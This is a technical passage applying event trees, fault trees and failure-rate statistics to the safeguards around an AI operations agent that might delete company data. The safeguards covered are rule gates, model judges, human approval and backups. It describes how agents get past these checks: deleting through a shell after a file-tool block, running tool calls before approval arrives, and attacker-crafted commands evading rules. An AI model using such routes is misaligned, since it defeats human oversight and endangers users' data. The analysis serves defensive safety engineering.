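"The reviewer was notified" is probably the most tempting weak criterion, because software records notifications automatically. By that criterion, the safeguard had succeeded in the 14:02 incident before the reviewer read anything. If the criterion is "The reviewer rejected the action before it ran", the safeguard failed. Chemical plants face the same problem with alarms. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* bases the credit for an alarm partly on the operator's training and response time, and partly on whether the alarm itself works.

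Even a recorded rejection may belong to the wrong request. Joshi warns that if a harness keeps only one "current request", a person's answer can apply to a request they never saw. Giving each request its own identifier avoids this. The reviewer may also have clicked "always allow" a month earlier. Joshi says such a permission can cover one exact command, all commands that begin the same way, or an entire tool. A permission for the whole tool would let the new deletion run without another request, and the analyst should count that as a failure of the review.

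A weak success criterion for the backup is "last night's backup finished successfully". This shows that the company has a copy, but not that staff can restore it. Nobody might have the decryption key, or copying the data back might take six hours.

### How to count an escalation

Escalation is the hardest response to classify because the action has not run but still might. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* therefore reports every result under two definitions. The first counts an escalation as a stop, so a check misses only the dangerous actions it allows, with or without a warning. The second counts an escalation as a miss, so only "block" is a success.

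Whether an escalation counts as a stop or a miss matters most for one judge, which escalated 47 of the 560 actions that deserved a block. The rule gate escalated 3, and the other three judges escalated 2, 12 and 17. The judge with 47 escalations allowed only 8 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 8 ÷ 560, or 1.4 per cent, if escalations count as stops, and (8 + 47) ÷ 560, or 9.8 per cent, if they count as misses. The next best judge missed 10.5 per cent under the first definition and 10.9 per cent under the second, so the lead over it is large under the first definition but small under the second.

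Yang reports that the choice of definition reversed five conclusions.

| Result | Escalation counts as a stop | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions that the frequent escalator missed | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and those of the other judges (0 means no linear relationship) | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a rule gate and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
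| Dangerous actions it added to those that the other three judges caught | 21 | 13 |
| Number of independent checks to which a pair containing this judge is equivalent | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

"Reversed" is a strong word for some of these changes. For example, the judge still adds 13 catches under the stricter definition, rather than 21. But all five changes go in the same direction, and counting escalations as stops always makes the judge that escalates more often look better. Yang attributes this to how readily a judge uses the "review" verdict and warns against reading it as a comparison of vendors.

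Under this definition, a check that escalated everything would get a perfect score. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an automated guard tested on 125 actions could catch every dangerous one only with a false-alarm rate of about 100 per cent. The reviewer would have had to do all the work of telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

Whether an escalation stops a deletion depends on what the system does next, and existing systems differ. In *Right to History* (2026), an action that waits beyond a configured time limit counts as rejected. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses for approval but can approve automatically if its owner has configured it to. Joshi found that four of five harnesses tested wait indefinitely, which prevents the deletion but leaves the task unfinished.

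The example deployment shows how much this can change the result. For simplicity, the example omits the rule gate and assumes the company uses the frequent escalator as its judge. Of ten dangerous proposals a year, the judge would allow an average of 0.14 and escalate 0.84. The example also assumes that the reviewer wrongly approves 30 per cent of the proposals the judge allowed, and that the backup fails 5 per cent of the time.

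| What happens to an escalated deletion | Deletions that run per year | Deletions not restored in time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers, and the system rejects it | 0.043 | 0.0021 |
| The reviewer wrongly approves 10 per cent | 0.13 | 0.0063 |
| The reviewer wrongly approves 30 per cent | 0.29 | 0.015 |
| Nobody answers, and the system approves it | 0.88 | 0.044 |

The last row is about twenty times the first, although the judge returned the same verdicts. If the system rejects an escalated action when a time limit expires, escalating prevents the deletion as well as blocking does, even with nobody on duty. But the time limit would also needlessly stop any harmless task that the judge escalated.

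Yang suggests counting an escalation as a stop where people are available to handle it. This works if the analyst only wants to know which dangerous actions the automated checks let through without asking anyone. It doesn't work in the example deployment, where the reviewer is a separate safeguard with its own failure rate. Counting escalations as stops would treat the reviewer as perfect on the 47 escalated actions, while still assuming a 30 per cent error rate on the other 8. The expected number of unrecovered deletions would then be 0.0021 a year. If the reviewer does no better on escalated actions than on others, the correct figure is 0.015, about seven times as high.

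In the example, the judge therefore succeeds only if it blocks the change. If it escalates the change instead, it has not met its criterion, and the sequence continues to the reviewer. An analyst who expects people to examine escalated changes more carefully can give escalation its own branch, with a separate probability that the reviewer fails. The 10 per cent in the table is an invented example of such a probability.

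If there is no person downstream, the analyst has to find out what the software does with an unanswered request. An email to a manager would not pause the agent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval while the agent is running is the only category of safeguard that pauses it for a human decision.

A useful escalation also has to reach someone who can decide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every such request identify who owns the decision, what the system has paused, what event will resume it, the evidence, and the available options. Without a named owner, a request could sit in a shared inbox until the time limit expires.

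The situation may change while the request waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the proposed call and, after approval, resumes it with the same parameters. This prevents the agent from changing the command after the reviewer has read it. But if the command deletes a folder that was empty at noon and holds a live database by three o'clock, running the same command will delete the database. The agent can also continue with other work in the meantime and might find another way to delete the folder.

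Rechecking the action after approval can help. *Faramesh* (2026) presents a system in which a person's approval updates the system's stored information instead of running the action directly. The system then evaluates the action again. *Right to History* similarly rechecks the agent's status, permissions and authorisation. Such a recheck would catch a permission withdrawn during the wait. To catch the newly occupied folder, the system would also have to check the folder's contents.

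### Partial success and badly set criteria

The IAEA treats failure as the logical opposite of success, so anything short of the criterion is a failure. If staff restore 39 of 40 tables in time, the backup has failed under the criterion above. That criterion may be too strict if the missing table holds old test results. The company could list the tables that must be restored within four hours, or create a separate end state for minor losses.

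Some functions require two partial successes. Suppose the company also wants to recover orders placed after the last backup. The backup restores the older data and a separate transaction log restores the new orders, so the criterion has to require both. If each fails 5 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. Adding recovery of the new orders to the criterion nearly doubles the failure probability, although the backup works as well as before.

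A badly chosen criterion can distort the result much more than this. Suppose the company runs 20 restoration drills. Staff start the restoration within four hours in all 20, but the data is usable within four hours in 19 and within one hour in 8. Without automated checks, three deletions a year reach the backup, because the reviewer approves 30 per cent of the ten proposed.

| Criterion for the backup | Failures in 20 drills | Estimated failures per year |
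|---|---|---|
| Restoration starts within four hours | 0 | 0 |
| Data is usable within four hours | 1 | 0.15 |
| Data is usable within one hour | 12 | 1.8 |

The first criterion is too lenient. It makes the company's backup appear never to fail, so the other three safeguards would seem to add nothing, and somebody could use the table to argue for removing the reviewer. The calculation would omit the drill in which the data came back too late.

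The third criterion is too strict if the business can manage for four hours without its data. By that criterion, the backup reduces the estimated harm from 3 incidents a year to only 1.8, whereas by the four-hour criterion it reduces it to 0.15. A company that chose the third criterion out of caution would underestimate the backup, and might then pay for faster storage when better review would have prevented more harm.

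The IAEA prefers realistic criteria for this reason. It accepts cautious criteria when analysts have nothing better, but tells them to record the choice and check that it does not dominate the result. The company could run the calculation with both time limits. If the one-hour limit changes which safeguard the company would improve first, the people who depend on the data should say how long they can work without it.

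## Drawing the event tree

The success criteria define failure for each safeguard. The event tree puts those failures in order and shows which combinations end in lost data. The IAEA suggests one tree for each group of initiating events, so the tree in this section covers only the ten unrequested deletions that the agent proposes each year. When a safeguard stops a harmless task, the sequence has a different initiating event and needs its own tree.

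### From a sketch to a tree

The IAEA considers it good practice to begin with an event sequence diagram, a flow chart of what equipment and people do after the initiating event. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft guide for oil and gas rigs, Cross and Youngblood (2018) first follow the intended response to a successful outcome, then go back to each box and ask what happens if that step fails. Their example is a "kick", in which fluid from the rock pushes into a well during drilling. The crew is meant to notice the kick, close the gap around the drill pipe and confirm that nothing is flowing up the pipe itself. When they consider how these steps could fail, Cross and Youngblood add more drastic measures, such as cutting through the pipe to seal the well.

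In the intended response for the operations agent, the agent proposes the deletion, the rule gate blocks it and the task closes. Asking what happens if each step fails adds the model judge, the reviewer and the backup to the sketch, in that order. The sketch is also a good place to note awkward details, such as where an escalation goes, and any simplifying assumptions.

The analyst then turns the sketch into a tree.

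1. **Choose the headings.** A heading is a question across the top of the tree, such as "Does the rule gate block the deletion?" The IAEA's headings are usually the systems that respond directly to the initiating event. They can also include human actions, or other events, that directly affect the outcome. The service that runs the judge's language model gets no heading, because its failure matters only through the judge.
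2. **Arrange them by time.** The usual order is the one in which the safeguards have to act. The IAEA allows a different order if it makes dependence easier to show or the tree smaller.
3. **Branch.** Each heading splits the path into success and failure.
4. **Remove branches** that cannot occur or cannot affect the outcome.
5. **Label each remaining path** with one of the end states already defined.

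The order of the safeguards in the tree determines which cases each failure rate covers. When the reviewer comes after both automated checks, the reviewer's failure rate has to apply to deletions that both checks missed, which may be harder to recognise than deletions in general. If the analyst put the reviewer first, the branch would need a rate for all ten proposals, although the reviewer never sees most of them.

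### Sixteen combinations, five sequences

Four safeguards that can each succeed or fail give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Eight of these begin with the rule gate blocking the deletion. The other three safeguards then have nothing to act on, so the eight combinations are one sequence. The same reasoning reduces the whole tree to five sequences.

| Sequence | Rule gate | Model judge | Reviewer | Backup | End state | Combinations covered |
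|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blocks | not needed | not needed | not needed | Action stopped (safe) | 8 |
| 2 | fails | blocks | not needed | not needed | Action stopped (safe) | 4 |
| 3 | fails | fails | rejects | not needed | Action stopped (safe) | 2 |
| 4 | fails | fails | fails | restores in time | Data deleted and restored within four hours (safe, after an interruption) | 1 |
| 5 | fails | fails | fails | fails | Data deleted and not restored (unsafe) | 1 |

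"Fails" includes an escalation by the gate or the judge. If the judge's escalations get their own branch, the judge's heading splits into block, escalate and allow, and the tree has eight sequences. Cross and Youngblood use a three-way split for what is inside the well's safety valve when it has to close, which can be nothing, drill pipe or casing. The probabilities of the three branches must add up to 1.

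A path can also stop branching because a failure has made the later safeguards irrelevant. In a simpler example from Cross and Youngblood, system A can handle the initiating event alone. If A fails, systems B and C must both work. If B works but C fails, the crew can still reduce the harm. If A and B both fail, neither C nor the crew can change the outcome, so the path doesn't branch for them. That tree also has four headings and five sequences, but a different shape.

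The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on event trees says that the frequencies of all the outcomes must add up to the frequency of the initiating event. Here the five rows must total ten a year. This check catches a lost branch but not a missing heading, because the outcomes of a tree without that heading would still total ten.

The IAEA also wants a written explanation with the tree, because the diagram "provides no reasoning, only the results of reasoning". For example, the "not needed" entry in the table's first row is based on the assumption that the agent doesn't try again after a block.

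### A fault tree for the reviewer

The event tree shows that the reviewer failed but not why. A fault tree under that heading gives the causes. The IAEA defines the fault tree's top event, the failure to be explained, by reversing the success criterion. For the reviewer, the top event is "the deletion runs when neither automated check has blocked it". This is broader than "the reviewer makes a mistake", because the deletion might run without anyone making a decision.

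Causes can be joined by OR, where any one of them is enough to produce the failure, or by AND, where all of them must occur. The reviewer's fault tree might have five causes joined by OR.

| How the review fails | Causes | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the request | N: the request never reaches the reviewer. P: the system goes ahead without an answer. | N AND P |
| The danger isn't visible | I: the request doesn't show what the change would delete. A: the reviewer approves without finding out. | I AND A |
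| Approval by habit | H: the reviewer approves without reading the request. | H alone |
| The answer comes too late | E: the deletion runs before the reviewer answers. | E alone |
| The approval was for something else | C: the command changes after the reviewer approves it. | C alone |

A request can get lost through an ordinary programming mistake. According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, pauses for approval by raising an exception, a signal that programs normally use to report errors. If a developer puts the pause inside code that catches every error, that code also catches the pause, and the request never goes out. Whether the deletion then runs depends on the code that follows, so N and P form an AND combination.

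According to the same documentation, an action can run too early if its code comes before the pause in the same step. That code runs before the person answers, and again when the agent resumes. A forum post, *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, describes a similar problem in Google's Antigravity editor. The agent asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited the file in the same turn, while the user was still reading the proposal. One user's account doesn't show how often this happens, but it is reason enough to include the cause.

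There is more evidence for missing information and careless approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

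Habit is harder to identify, because an approval looks the same in the log whether or not the reviewer read the request. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last, while the average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period. Reviewers may have begun approving by habit, but the agents' code may also have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

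A changed command is the easiest of these causes to prevent by design. Mastra, which makes another agent framework, advises developers to cancel an approval if the tool or its arguments have changed since the reviewer saw them.

The 30 per cent assumed for the reviewer has to cover all five parts of the fault tree. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 28 per cent of dangerous requests, and 3 per cent of deletions run regardless of the reviewer's answer. If the two are independent, the total is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.03, or about 0.30. Training the reviewers could reduce only the 28 per cent. A test that scored their answers without checking whether the deletion ran would miss the 3 per cent.

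### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of causes that together are enough to produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one cause leaves a set that is no longer enough. The reviewer's fault tree has five minimal cut sets: {N, P}, {I, A}, {H}, {E} and {C}. The sets with a single member deserve a close look because one cause is enough to produce the top event, but two causes that often occur together can matter more than a rare single cause.

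In that tree the minimal cut sets can be read straight from the table. It takes more work when the same cause appears in several places. Suppose the company requires two reviewers to approve each change, and consider only approval by habit (H₁ and H₂) and the deletion running early (E). The review fails if

(H₁ OR E) AND (H₂ OR E).

Taking one cause from each bracket gives four combinations: H₁ with H₂, H₁ with E, E with H₂, and E with itself. The two that pair E with a reviewer's habit are not minimal, because E alone is enough. That leaves {H₁, H₂} and {E}. With a second reviewer, one person's habit is no longer enough to let the deletion through, but the deletion can still run early.

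Cross and Youngblood give the example of a device that closes the gap around the drill pipe. Either of its two control units can operate it, but five of the eight minimal cut sets in its fault tree contain only one event. One of these events is a leak in a valve that carries the hydraulic fluid from both units. The spare unit doesn't protect against a failure at the point where the two units' pipes join.

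### Showing what the safeguards share

The IAEA recommends tabulating what each system depends on before drawing the fault trees. For the agent, the table could start like this.

| Safeguard | Harness passes on the action | Language-model service | Staff login system | Agent's credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gate | needed | | | |
| Model judge | needed | needed | | |
| Reviewer | needed | | needed | |
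| Backup | | | needed | must not be able to delete the copies |

The first column shows that three safeguards depend on the harness. If the harness runs a deletion without passing it to the rule gate, the judge and the reviewer, all three fail at once. Once the agent has proposed the deletion, sequence 5 therefore occurs if the harness skips the checks and the restoration fails. That is two failures, although the sequence appears to require four separate ones. The analyst should enter the harness failure under the same name in all three fault trees. Otherwise the calculation would treat it as three unrelated failures and greatly underestimate the sequence's probability.

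The last column concerns the credential, the key or password that gives the agent access to the company's systems. Suppose one credential lets the agent delete both the production data and the backup copies. Many programmers unknowingly have a similar arrangement. Zhong and colleagues point out that the version-control program Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with the project.

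If every deletion would also destroy the backup, the analyst removes the backup's success branch, which eliminates sequence 4. Every deletion that the reviewer lets through then ends in the unsafe state. If only some deletions would destroy the backup, the tree needs another heading, "Do the backup copies survive?", between the reviewer and the backup. If they don't survive, the path goes directly to the unsafe state because there is nothing to restore. The tree then has six sequences.

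Suppose 1 in 10 of the deletions that run also destroys the copies. Without automated checks, three deletions run each year, and the number not restored is 3 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.435. The original tree gave 0.15, so leaving out the shared credential would understate the losses by a factor of almost three.

The analyst can instead put the shared credential in the backup's fault tree, as the combination "the command covers the backup copies AND the agent's credential can delete them". The second condition describes the system's design, so it is either true or false. Engineers call this a house event. Setting it to false shows the benefit of a separate credential, which in this example returns the figure to 0.15. Staff who restore data with a separate credential can also revoke the agent's credential to stop it without locking themselves out.

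Safeguards can also fail together even when they share no parts. Yang found this with language models that tended to miss the same actions. This kind of dependence won't appear in a dependency table, so the analyst needs test results to measure it.

### Errors in the drawing

One common error in drawing an event tree is to include a safeguard that never checks the action. Zhong and colleagues found this in 77 of their 290 reports. The harness had rules for its file tools, but those rules did not cover commands the agent ran in a shell, a general-purpose command line. The agent could therefore use the shell to delete a file after the harness blocked the deletion through the file tool. In the records, this error appears as deletions with no verdict from the safeguard. The analyst can look for it in advance by attempting a deletion through each available tool, in an isolated copy of the system,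 and checking which safeguards respond. If a safeguard does not respond to a deletion through a given tool, that tool's path should not branch at the safeguard's heading.

Another error is to draw **one system as two headings**. A "command filter" in the vendor's brochure and a "rule gate" in the company's documents may be the same program reading the same list. If it misses 1 deletion in 10, drawing it twice makes the miss rate look like 1 in 100. The two would have identical rows in the dependency table, and the logs would contain no case where the first missed a deletion and the second blocked it. But with ten proposals a year, the first would miss only about one, so finding no such case would prove little. Running a few hundred test deletions would settle the question much sooner.

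The tree may also omit a path that bypasses the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions. A user's standing permission for any Python command would let those commands skip the classifier, so Anthropic suspends such permissions while auto mode is on. The 25 per cent figure comes from programmers' sessions and may not apply to a company's production systems, but those systems could have a similar setting.

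This omission shows up as deletions in the database's log that have no matching request in the safeguards' records. The remedy is a new first heading, "Does the change go through the checks?" Its "no" branch leads directly to the backup and adds two sequences, for a total of seven. Suppose 1 in 20 of the ten yearly proposals takes this route, so 0.5 deletions a year run unchecked. If the automated checks and the reviewer together let through 1 in 100 of the other 9.5, about 0.1 more will run each year. More than 80 per cent of the deletions that run would then have bypassed the checks, and a better model judge would not stop them.

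## Estimating how often automated safeguards fail

Every failure branch in the event tree needs a probability. For a rule gate or a model judge, an analyst can estimate it by running the safeguard on actions that people have labelled dangerous or harmless and counting its mistakes.

### Misses and false alarms

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the number of dangerous actions it missed divided by the number of dangerous actions in the test. The rule gate that Yang tested allowed 75 of the 560 actions it should have blocked, or 13.4 per cent, and escalated another three. Only a block counts as success in the example deployment, so the gate's probability of failure there is 78 ÷ 560, or 13.9 per cent.

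This fraction excludes harmless actions because the event tree starts from a dangerous proposal. Including them would also hide the failures. Only about 1 task in 1,000 involves a dangerous proposal, so a gate that allowed everything would be right on about 99.9 per cent of tasks.

Testing the safeguard on harmless actions measures how often it raises a false alarm. Yang counted false alarms on the 379 actions that should have been allowed to run. Both counts exclude another 180 actions that should have triggered only a warning.

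A low false-alarm rate can still interrupt many tasks if the safeguard checks every call the agent makes. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as $1-(1-p)^n$, where each of $n$ calls independently has a false-alarm probability $p$. The agents in its test made about 15 calls per run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per call for auto mode's classifier, which gives a 5.8 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 15 calls. At this rate, the company would have about 580 harmless tasks interrupted a year, compared with 40 if the safeguard checked only the final change.

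The company can't measure either error rate directly from its live system. A gate that blocks 2 per cent of actions may be blocking the right ones or the wrong ones. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that allow and block rates can suggest which cases to investigate, but measuring error rates requires cases with known labels.

### How much a clean test proves

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 dangerous actions that its coding agent had attempted in employees' real sessions. The classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different.

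For nine misses in 52 actions, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the true miss rate runs from about 8 to 30 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a test of 52 actions would produce nine or more misses 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were at the upper limit, the test would produce nine or fewer misses 2.5 per cent of the time.

If a test produces no misses, there is a shortcut. A safeguard with miss rate $p$ catches all $n$ dangerous actions with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

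$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a safeguard misses nothing in $n$ tests, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$ (the "rule of three"). On one of Yang's test sets, none of the 129 dangerous actions got past both the rule gate and a judge. The miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 129, or 2.3 per cent.

| Tests without a miss | Upper 95 per cent limit | Time to collect them at ten dangerous proposals a year |
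|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3 years |
| 129 | 2.3% | 13 years |
| 300 | 1% | 30 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 years |

A single miss would raise the number of tests needed to show a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The company therefore can't wait for its own agent to produce the cases and has to write or generate most of them. The cases also have to be independent. A hundred variants of each of 30 deletion commands make 3,000 tests, but if the gate handles all the variants of a command alike, they provide little more evidence than 30 tests would.

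The same rule applies to false alarms. The system in *Parallax* blocked none of 50 harmless actions under its default settings, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6 per cent. With its classifier switched on for every type of action, it blocked 18 of the 50. Most of these errors came from the classifier, which was trained to recognise hostile text, not to judge an agent's actions.

### When the test differs from the job

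The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is reliable only if the test actions resemble those the agent will propose, and for Yang's rule gate this assumption mattered far more than the number of tests.

| Test set | Connection with the rule gate | Dangerous actions missed | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Developers tuned the rules on it | 8 of 129 (6.2%) | 3% to 12% |
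| Independent | The project team wrote it later, and added a rule when a case exposed a gap | 21 of 344 (6.1%) | 4% to 9% |
| External | Held out from development; covers areas such as cloud accounts that the default rules do not target | 46 of 87 (52.9%) | 42% to 64% |

The first two intervals both lie far below 52.9 per cent. The overall rate of 13.4 per cent is an average weighted by how many cases Yang took from each set. If half the dangerous actions resembled the external set, the overall rate would be about 30 per cent. For the operations agent, the gate would let through 0.6 of the ten yearly proposals at the lowest rate and 5.3 at the highest.

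All three sets came from the project that built the gate. Yang also ran the gate and three judges on 558 risky command-line snippets collected by another team. If warnings and escalations count as misses, the gate missed 77 per cent and the judges missed 60 to 73 per cent. Some of these misses may reflect disagreement over which snippets should be blocked, but the results give little reason to assume that a miss rate will carry over to a new job.

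Test cases can also reveal the answer. Many of Yang's included a written description that named the threat. On the external set, a judge from DeepSeek missed 5 of 87 dangerous actions without the description and none with it. In real use, a dangerous action such as deleting the wrong folder usually comes without such a description.

The model behind a judge may also change during the test. Yang requested claude-opus-5 for one judge, but the service used claude-opus-4-8 for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name in each response. The older model judged 79 per cent of the dangerous actions in the external set but only 32 per cent of those in the internal set, so any comparison of the two sets would have partly reflected the difference between the models.

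A new version of a model can change the balance between misses and false alarms. With escalations counted as stops, claude-sonnet-4-6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless ones. Its successor, claude-sonnet-5, missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms. A company that upgraded might welcome the drop in false alarms without noticing that the new judge missed over four times as many dangerous actions.

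The model version doesn't explain the whole difference. An earlier run, recorded as using the same older model, had 38 misses and only 6 false alarms under different test conditions. The company should log the model version on every call and repeat the labelled test whenever the version or the judge's instructions change.

Yang's tests also had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write a deletion that matches none of them, and the gate will miss that deletion every time, whatever its average miss rate on a fixed test. Miss rates measured on attacks don't carry over to ordinary traffic either. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks on auto mode, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic. Deletions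 that an attacker starts need their own tree, with miss rates from tests in which attackers could try again after each failure.

### What monitors achieved in 2026

Auto mode's results varied widely between tests. Besides the 52 real actions, Anthropic tested it on clearly dangerous commands planted in a coding study, and it blocked 937 of 1,053. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation. Its 128 prompts requested jobs such as cleaning up old branches of a code project or cancelling a running job, and made the user's aim clear but not the target, the extent or the risk. In that evaluation, 115 of 142 dangerous actions went ahead, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

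That is a miss rate of 81 per cent, against Anthropic's 17. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, so their figure isn't an average for ordinary work. The result is still plausible, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Ambiguous requests create many chances for that mistake. Anthropic's sample of 52 actions may also lack some difficult cases, because it included only actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, not dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

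Other monitors judge an agent's whole run. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) tested a family of small guard models on two public collections of labelled runs, R-Judge and ATBench. The table below shows results for the version most accurate on ATBench, with false-alarm rates derived from the published scores.

Clearer rules can reduce both kinds of error. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared models that check tool calls against 28 rules. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover raised the detection rate of all 23 models available for the comparison and reduced false alarms for 21. Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve, and the test calls were synthetic. The table includes one of the models, Jev 1.14.

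| Monitor | Test cases | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode | Clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | not measured |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | R-Judge | 12% | about 6% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | ATBench | 24% of 497 | 19% of 503 |
| Jev 1.14 | Rules without examples | 11% | 31% of 252 |
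| Jev 1.14 | Rules with examples | 2% | 5% of 252 |

Nearly half the runs in ATBench are unsafe, and about 80 per cent of the guard model's alarms there are correct. In the example deployment, only 10 of 10,000 tasks involve a dangerous proposal. With the same error rates, the model would catch seven or eight of those 10 and raise about 1,890 false alarms, so about 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the common F1 score because it depends on the share of harmful cases in the test, and instead reports the proportion of harmful runs a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

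Pramod and colleagues also want an alarm to count only if it is raised after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the harm is complete. An ordinary benchmark would give full credit to an alarm raised after the database was lost.

Some dangerous commands can't be recognised from their text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a routine command to remove old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, while in another the project's build instructions make it delete the source code. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command causes this kind of damage, each paired with a safe task that uses the same command.

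With five systems that judged the command's text, 63 to 94 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 72 per cent when nothing checked the agent. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. With Caper, 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked one of the 102 matching safe tasks. The team designed the benchmark around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the gap may be smaller on other tests. A company whose agent can run scripts should include deletions hidden inside scripts in its test set.

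### Safeguards that act after harm begins

A recovery safeguard fails unless somebody or something notices the harm, stops it from spreading and undoes it before the deadline. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that makes the agent do all this itself. Each of its rules names a tool, describes in plain language the harm to look for after the agent uses that tool, and gives a remedy. If the agent finds the harm, it carries out the remedy and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

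Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on risky tasks with three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The table includes only the tasks in which harm occurred.

| Agent | Harmful incidents | Detected | Successfully remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | all 122 in the categories with a possible remedy |
| Handles household objects | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
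| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

These rates say almost nothing about restoring a deleted database. The coding agent deleted sensitive files in eight tasks, and AIR detected all eight deletions. But Xiao and colleagues classed deletion as irreversible and did not count restoration. Even the detection result is weak evidence, since eight successes in eight attempts allow a miss rate of up to 31 per cent. (The rule of three would give 37.5 per cent, because the approximation is rough for such small tests.)

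AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, which gives an upper limit of about 3.5 per cent on its false-alarm rate. However, the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for reasons unrelated to AIR, so some runs may have given AIR little to check.

The detection rates are probably also optimistic, because the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of each risk. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection for the coding agent fell to 85 per cent, and some remedies were impossible, such as "restore deleted file". AIR also relies on the agent that caused the harm to recognise it.

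Agents can find it harder to recognise harm than to undo it. Wu and colleagues tested the file system built by Zhong and colleagues, which shows an agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the changes. The agent reversed at least one change in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

In the example deployment, restoration drills serve as the labelled test for the backup. One failure in the 20 drills described earlier matches the assumed failure rate of 5 per cent, but the exact confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 25 per cent. Without automated checks, three deletions a year reach the backup, so between 0.004 and 0.75 a year would go unrecovered. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 drills without a failure.

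A drill may also leave out the hardest part, noticing that data is missing, because it usually begins with somebody announcing the loss. Suppose staff fail to notice a real deletion in time in 10 per cent of cases, and restoration fails in 5 per cent of the rest. The backup's probability of failure is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent, nearly three times the 5 per cent measured in drills.

### Limits that make an action impossible

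A rule gate and a model judge both estimate whether an action is dangerous, and either can be wrong about any action. A permission limit doesn't depend on such an estimate. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete from the production database, every deletion it attempts there fails, even a disguised one. The disadvantage is that the limit also blocks requested deletions. The operations agent has to clear old files, so the company could apply the limit to the database but not to every folder.

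Repeating the same attempt 3,000 times would reveal little about such a limit, because the result depends on whether the setting is correct and would be the same every time. A limit fails when someone has configured it wrongly, or when the agent can cause the same harm by a route that the limit doesn't cover.

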